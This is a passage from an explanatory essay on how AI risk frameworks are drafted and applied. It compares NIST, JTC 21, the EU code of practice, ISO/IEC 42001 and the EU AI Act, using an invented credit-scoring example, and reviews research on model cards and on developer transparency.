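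NIST still consults on other subjects. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting, prompted by the same Action Plan, of more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. They discussed how to respond to attacks on AI systems and harms from malfunctions, and identified gaps in NIST's existing guidelines. Such consultation can still improve guidance considerably where the government has not already decided on the answer.

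### How Europe drafts a standard

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, develops the European standards for the AI Act. Its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Each sends experts to working groups, which write the text. The national bodies then comment on a complete draft and vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. This slow process helped delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

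Large companies can't vote directly because national delegations cast the votes, but they still have an advantage. Each national body usually forms its position in its own committee, so a company with staff in five countries can send someone to all five committees and to the European working group, while a charity with one AI specialist has to choose among them. The European organisations that represent trade unions and consumer groups can attend meetings and comment, but they can't vote. Most people outside the committees first see a draft at the public enquiry, when the experts have already settled much of it.

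In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent came from civil society.

These figures show who took part, but not how much influence they had. Business members disagree with each other. For example, a bank that buys models may want stricter rules for suppliers than the suppliers do. Companies also know how their systems work and will have to apply the standard, so a committee without them would probably write a poor one. The imbalance is more worrying for decisions that need no engineering knowledge, such as how many people a system may wrongly reject. JTC 21 has responded with a task group on inclusiveness, which encourages under-represented groups to take part and explains the work to them in newsletters. This helps people follow the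 drafts, but it doesn't give them a vote or the money to attend.

### How the EU code was drafted

The European Commission instead appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write its code of practice on general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, including AI developers, researchers, civil society groups and copyright holders. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025.

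This process was faster than a standards committee and let far more people take part, but participants had no vote. Their numbers also limited discussion. If each of 1,000 people spoke for two minutes, a single round would take 33 hours, so the chairs had to rely mainly on written comments and decide for themselves which ones mattered.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the process favoured the large AI developers, which had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission said that these companies were the code's main addressees and that it made the minutes available to the other participants. It was reasonable to ask developers whether a safety test was feasible, but a participant who reads the minutes afterwards can't question a developer's claim that a test would cost too much, and the chairs may have heard no other estimate.

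The second draft required providers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of further risks to consider, and it did not return to the compulsory list. This change went against groups concerned with discrimination. Whether the developers caused it is as hard to prove as Berkeley's influence on NIST, since the chairs may have decided that the Act's term "systemic risk" fitted other dangers better.

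The developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. This is evidence against the claim that industry wrote the code, although a company can win many concessions and still object to the rest.

### Whether affected people change the text

NIST's records contain little evidence that people took part independently of an organisation. For the first workshop, NIST (2021) suggested participants from government, industry and academia "with an understanding of AI concepts". That is sensible for a technical discussion, but it would discourage people such as a caller who can't use a voice menu because of a stammer. The framework's second draft gave end users and affected people "an important consultative role", but its examples of who would fill that role were trade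 groups, standards bodies, researchers and advocacy groups, most of which speak on behalf of others.

Advocacy groups can raise questions that developers might avoid. ACLU (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union's comment on the second draft, asked for more guidance on whether to build or use an AI system at all, including guidance on non-AI alternatives. It also asked NIST to address the conflict between an organisation's profits and the interests of people who bear the risk. In version 1.0, MANAGE 2.1 covers non-AI alternatives, but the text on profits largely keeps the first draft's admission that the framework alone will not provide the right incentives.

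Research on other US agencies suggests that such groups usually have less influence than business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to move the final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other groups wanted. Those rules were binding, so the result may not apply fully to voluntary guidance. An agency that depends on companies to adopt its text might well listen to them more.

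Nobody appears to have done a similar study of the AI frameworks, although NIST's published comments would allow one. Researchers could list every change that each commenter requested and check whether it appeared in the next draft. They would need to compare the number of successful requests as well as the success rate. For example, if companies made 300 requests, community groups made 30, and NIST accepted a fifth of each, companies would obtain 60 changes and community groups six.

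Influence would still be hard to distinguish from agreement in such a study, because an agency may adopt a suggestion it already planned to follow. Written replies to comments would help. The Berkeley researchers proposed something similar for NIST's Playbook, asking the agency to give feedback to people who submit material and let them revise and resubmit it. This would be most useful to groups commenting for the first time, which may have identified a real harm but described it in a way the drafters could not use.

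## One credit-scoring model under four frameworks

A large bank that lends in both the US and the EU may have to deal with several of these frameworks at once. In this invented example, a bank with $400 billion in assets builds a model to score applicants for personal loans and plans to launch it in 2028. The model uses 40 facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and length of credit history, to predict their chance of defaulting within a year. It combines several hundred small decision trees, so it is not affected by the dispute over whether logistic regression counts as AI in EU law. The bank receives 600,000 applications a year, 200,000 of them in the EU, and refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 8 per cent.

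Before launch, testers run the model on 20,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans, to see how many good customers it would have turned away:

| Past borrowers who repaid | Number | Model would refuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the country in the last three years | 1,500 | 270 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 18,500 | 1,480 | 8% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 8 to 12 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Recent arrivals have short local credit histories, which the model treats as a risk. About 10,000 recent arrivals who would repay apply each year, so roughly 1,000 of them miss out on a loan because of the gap. The bank earns about $300 on a typical loan, so it loses about $300,000 a year. If it bought credit records from applicants' previous countries, it could cut the refusal rate for this group to 11 per cent, but the records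 would cost $1.5 million a year and bring in only about $210,000.

### What the bank has to do about the gap

Under the US bank guidance of April 2026, the model needs a rigorous review because it affects a large loan portfolio. The Federal Reserve text suggests testing it on borrowers and periods the developers did not use and checking data quality. But the guidance counts only financial consequences, and $300,000 a year is trivial to a bank of this size, so validators could approve the model without mentioning recent arrivals. If defaults later fall outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank can recalibrate or rebuild the model, or adjust its output with an "overlay", such as adding a percentage point to every prediction.

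A bank that follows NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is more likely to notice the gap, because MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness. Under MEASURE 2.5, testers also document how far their results apply beyond the conditions of development, so they should record that the test covers only people the bank had already lent to. Recent arrivals who got loans under the old rules may have been unusually safe customers, so the new model could refuse more than 18 per cent of all recent arrivals who would repay. Executives take responsibility for the decision and may decide that the gap is within the bank's risk tolerance.

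Under ISO/IEC 42001, the responsible manager could accept the gap after assessing its effect on applicants, and the bank could keep its certificate.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that could force the bank to change the model. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, and the Act's duties for high-risk uses will already apply when the bank launches the model. As the provider, the bank must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Using foreign credit records is feasible, so the bank would struggle to defend the 18 per cent rate by arguing that the records cost more than they earn. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 per cent maximum that Dhiman lists applies to banned practices.

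| | Bank guidance | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers, and validators who can get the model changed | Executives, the project team and assessors who did not build the model | Top management and the manager responsible for the risk | The bank, as both provider and deployer |
| What they test | Design, data, and predictions against actual defaults | Seven characteristics, including fairness | Whatever the bank's risk assessment calls for | Performance against thresholds set beforehand, and accuracy for particular groups |
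| Who sets the acceptable error | The bank | The bank, within the law | The bank | The bank first, but an authority can disagree |
| What triggers a new review | Changes in customers, products, markets or data, or results outside the bank's thresholds | The bank's own schedule and monitoring | Planned dates and significant changes | Evidence from use, and substantial changes to the system |
| What happens on failure | The bank adjusts or rebuilds the model | Managers choose a response, which may be to switch it off | Corrective action, with the certificate at risk | Correction or withdrawal, and possibly a fine |

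The Act covers only the bank's European lending. The bank could buy foreign credit records for its EU applicants but keep refusing 18 per cent of creditworthy recent arrivals in the US, unless discrimination law there gave it a reason to stop.

### Adding an assistant that explains refusals

The bank refuses 90,000 applicants a year and now wants to use a language model to explain each refusal. Staff compare 1,000 of its explanations with the output of a separate program that calculates which facts lowered each score most. The language model gives the wrong main reason in 30 cases. At that rate it would mislead about 2,700 people a year, some of whom might spend months paying off a credit card when the real problem was a short credit history.

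| | Scoring model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance | Applies | Does not apply, because the assistant is generative |
| NIST framework | Applies | Applies, with extra actions from the Generative AI Profile |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Applies if the certificate covers lending | Applies on the same condition, after a new risk and impact assessment |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties | Transparency duties, and high-risk duties if it helps evaluate applicants |

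US law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program writes the letter, so the gap in the bank guidance matters less than it might seem. In the EU, the bank must tell people they are talking to an AI system. An assistant that only explains finished decisions is probably not high-risk itself. It would become high-risk if the bank let it recommend applicants for a second look, because it would then be helping to judge whether they are creditworthy.

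The Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. If the bank relies on even the more limited assistant to provide this explanation, an invented reason could breach a duty that applies because the scoring model is high-risk. It would be safer for the separate program to choose the reasons and for the assistant to put them into plain language. Staff would then need to test only whether the wording changes the meaning.

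### Nine documents and their jobs

Following all four frameworks produces a good deal of paper:

| Document | Its job | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Shows who owns each model, where the bank uses it and which version is live | Bank guidance (as common practice), NIST |
| Validation report | Gives the reviewers' tests, objections and verdict | Bank guidance |
| Risk register | Lists each risk with its rating, owner and response | Common practice under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 |
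| Statement of applicability | Lists the controls the bank chose or left out, with reasons | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Impact assessment | Describes who could suffer harm, and how | ISO/IEC 42001, and Article 27 of the Act |
| Technical documentation | Lets an authority check the system against the law | The Act |
| Logs | Record what the system did, and when | The Act |
| Model card | Summarises the model's purpose, results and limits for users | Custom |
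| Data sheet | Describes where the training data came from and how people selected and labelled them | The Act, where relevant |

The technical documentation is the most demanding requirement. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists nine items: a general description, the design and development, performance and control, the choice of metrics, the risk management system, later changes, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring after release. Within these, the provider has to explain its trade-offs and report accuracy for specific groups. The people responsible for test reports have to sign and date them. The provider can also describe planned changes, much as medical device makers do in the FDA's change control plans.

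The provider must finish this documentation before release and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* allows smaller companies to use a simplified form, but this bank is too large to qualify.

The bank can use a single report of the test on 20,000 borrowers, with the data, method, date and signatures, as evidence for the validation report, the NIST record on fairness, the ISO impact assessment and the technical documentation. Conclusions drawn under one framework are harder to reuse. The validators asked whether the model would lose the bank money, so an authority that wants to know about discrimination can't rely on their approval.

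The Act's impact assessment also requires information that the model's developers may not have. The European Commission's *Article 27* makes deployers of credit-scoring systems describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could affect, the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Much of this depends on the lending staff. If a second bank bought the same model but let staff overrule its refusals, the two banks would need different assessments. The deployer has to notify the authority of the results and update the assessment when it is out of date. The deployer can build on a data protection impact assessment it has already done.

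Providers and deployers generally have to keep the model's logs for at least six months, but its predictions cover a year. A provider or deployer that deleted the logs as soon as the law allowed, and kept no other record of the scores, could not compare those predictions with the outcomes.

### The seven cases compared

The bank's four frameworks come from a wider group that also covers medical devices, generative models and agents, and the most capable models.

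| Case | Object | Legal force | Meaning of risk | Source of tolerance | Treatment of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance | Quantitative models | Non-binding | Financial loss from a wrong or misused model | The bank | Review depends on how much the model matters and what changed |
| Medical devices | Devices that contain software | FDA authorisation is binding | Harm to health, property or the environment | The maker proposes, FDA reviews | FDA can approve listed changes in advance |
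| NIST framework | Any AI system | Voluntary | Likelihood and severity of harm to people, organisations, society or the environment | The organisation, within the law | Repeat the functions throughout the life cycle |
| Generative AI and agent guidance | Models that produce content, and agents that act | Voluntary | As for NIST, with particular attention to false content or harmful actions | The organisation | Monitor behaviour, keep logs and require approval for risky actions |
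| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | Voluntary, with certificates | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, including effects on people | The organisation | Repeat assessments, with yearly audits |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | High-risk AI systems | Binding from December 2027 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider first, then the authorities | Continuous process, with a new conformity assessment after a substantial change |
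| Frontier frameworks | The most capable models | Company policy, with some legal backing | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | The developer | Test new models, and sometimes revise the thresholds |

In every row of the table, an organisation first proposes how much risk is acceptable. The FDA is the only outside body listed that routinely has to agree before release. Most of the others can act only afterwards, if at all. Comparing frameworks by the length of their requirements can obscure this difference, because a hundred pages of voluntary guidance may constrain the bank less than one reviewer who can refuse permission.

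### Making a crosswalk

Companies that follow several frameworks often use a crosswalk to find out where one piece of evidence might serve more than one purpose. Dhiman's 2026 paper builds one for ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the Act. The work comes down to four steps:

1. Extract the roles, life-cycle stages, risk concepts, controls and evidence requirements from each text.
2. Match the items that deal with the same subject. One item may match several others.
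3. Group the matches under a few stable headings. Dhiman uses eight, including data quality, human oversight and monitoring.
4. Link each control back to the clause, subcategory or article it came from, and forward to the documents that prove someone carries it out.

The links make the table easier to maintain. When legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties, for example, a company with such a table could change the date and leave the controls alone. Three of the headings show what the bank would find:

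| Heading | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST | EU AI Act | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact | Clause 6.1 | Map and Measure | Article 9 | Under the first two, managers can accept the 10-point gap. Article 9 requires design changes where feasible. |
| Data | Annex A data controls | Map and Measure | Article 10 | A policy for the whole bank does not show that this model's data represent recent arrivals well enough. |
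| Monitoring | Clauses 9 and 10 | Manage | Articles 72 and 73 | Only the Act requires reports of serious incidents to an authority. |

A bank that only ticked all three columns would wrongly conclude that it had finished. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance, and gives three reasons why matching headings do not make requirements equivalent. Two of the reasons are that the texts differ in legal force and in what they govern. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation, while the Act covers a system with a particular purpose.

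The third difference is how they decide what is risky. The credit model is high-risk under the Act because legislators put credit scoring on a list, and it would be high-risk even if the testers had found no gap. Under NIST, the bank measures the risk in context and might call it modest. Dhiman rightly advises recording such verdicts separately, because an average of a legal category and a measured error rate would be meaningless.

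A crosswalk can also hide differences in the strength of the verbs. It might put MEASURE 2.11 and Article 9 both under "bias", although the bank can meet MEASURE 2.11 by documenting the gap, while Article 9 requires the bank to reduce it where feasible. The more a crosswalk condenses the texts, the more of these differences it loses. Dhiman cites another crosswalk that reduces the same three documents to twelve controls for transport systems.

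Legislators can decide that following one framework counts towards complying with another. Colorado's original AI law allowed a legal defence based on the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, though the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The EU does something similar through harmonised standards.

Dhiman's paper is a useful warning about crosswalks but weaker evidence that they save work. Nobody has yet tested its crosswalk in a company. In a one-paragraph credit-scoring example, the paper claims that one set of documents can serve certification, internal governance and the Act at once, but it doesn't check any document against all three. The bank's validation report shows how this approach can fail.

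### What published model cards contain

Most of the bank's documents are private, so researchers have mainly studied the public ones. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts millions of them, many with model cards. Google researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard summary of what a model is for and how well it works. The bank might read several model cards before choosing a model for its assistant.

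*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used keywords to find the sections of 32,111 model cards from October 2022. About 74 per cent described the training, but only 17.4 per cent covered limitations and 15.4 per cent evaluation. Two studies provide more recent figures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

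| Study | Sample | What counted | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Technical limitations in the extracted record | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | A safety risk assessment in the extracted record | 9.8% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | Safety-related content, found by keywords | 75.2% |

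The 75 per cent and 10 per cent figures are compatible because the most popular models have fuller cards, and because a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can match a keyword search without describing any test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on such disclaimers and did not specify how the model was evaluated or when it failed. Only 21.2 per cent of the models had a card or licence that mentioned an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba, for instance, had published a policy for its Qwen models, but neither their cards nor their licences mentioned it.

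Some of the lowest figures are probably due more to the tool than to the developers. Erfan and colleagues found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 records, although Liang and colleagues had found enough sections on use to analyse their contents. The tool also recorded a description for 99.99 per cent of the models, so the records would look nearly complete to anyone counting filled fields, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

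*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a smaller set of 100 Hugging Face model cards and found a similar gap between technical and safety content. Over 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while fewer than 20 per cent gave details about how to interpret its output.

Popularity is a poor guide for a buyer choosing among well-known models. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the amount of safety-related content within the top 500. In the 2022 data, the top 100 cards covered limitations more often than cards in general (39 per cent against 17.4 per cent), but that comparison includes thousands of obscure models. A research paper and a named dataset are better signs. Erfan and colleagues found limitations in 49 per cent of the records that had both, and in 7 per cent of those with neither.

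### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large developers publish more than model cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

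The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and the use and effects of their models. They disclosed more about tests, but often not enough for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a model's high test score comes from memorization.

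The fall since 2024 partly reflects changes to the index. It added new companies, including the two with the lowest scores, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

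Developers may also be telling regulators things they do not tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a shift towards private disclosure, and uneven progress among 13 organisations in documenting their models' effects. The credit model's technical documentation would also be disclosed privately, so a regulator could read the error rate for recent arrivals, but an applicant the bank had refused generally could not.

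### Whether paperwork replaces safety

Critics of these documents worry that companies will spend their time describing safety instead of improving it. Scoring the documents increases that risk. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to report tests of language models, with a score for completeness, and acknowledges that developers might use a high score for "safetywashing". The score measures how fully developers reported a test, not how good the test was. The transparency index has the same limitation. The credit-scoring bank could earn a point for publishing the 18 per cent refusal rate and lose none for failing to reduce it.

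There is little evidence that better documentation makes systems safer. In one of the few experiments, by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Over the next three weeks, weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This suggests that cards influence which models people choose, but downloads don't measure how safely people use them.

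The case for keeping records is clearer after something goes wrong. Suppose the bank buys the foreign credit records, and nine months after launch a software update stops the model from reading them. The refusal rate for creditworthy recent arrivals rises from 11 back to 18 per cent. By the time the bank notices, two months later, it has wrongly refused about 120 people it would otherwise have accepted.

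Staff can use logs of each applicant's data, score and model version to trace the increase to the day of the update. They can then rescore the affected applicants and offer loans to those who qualify. The validation report will show whether anyone tested what the model does when foreign records are missing. Without the logs and the report, the bank could repair the software but would have no reliable way to find the 120 people, and an auditor would have to rely on the bank's own account of what happened.

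That is a strong argument for logs, version histories and signed test results. It is a much weaker argument for a model card that only warns of lower accuracy for "some groups", because an investigator could not have used that warning. The critics are right about documents like that model card. An auditor can tell the two kinds of document apart by picking a figure, such as the 18 per cent, and asking the bank to reproduce it from the stored data.
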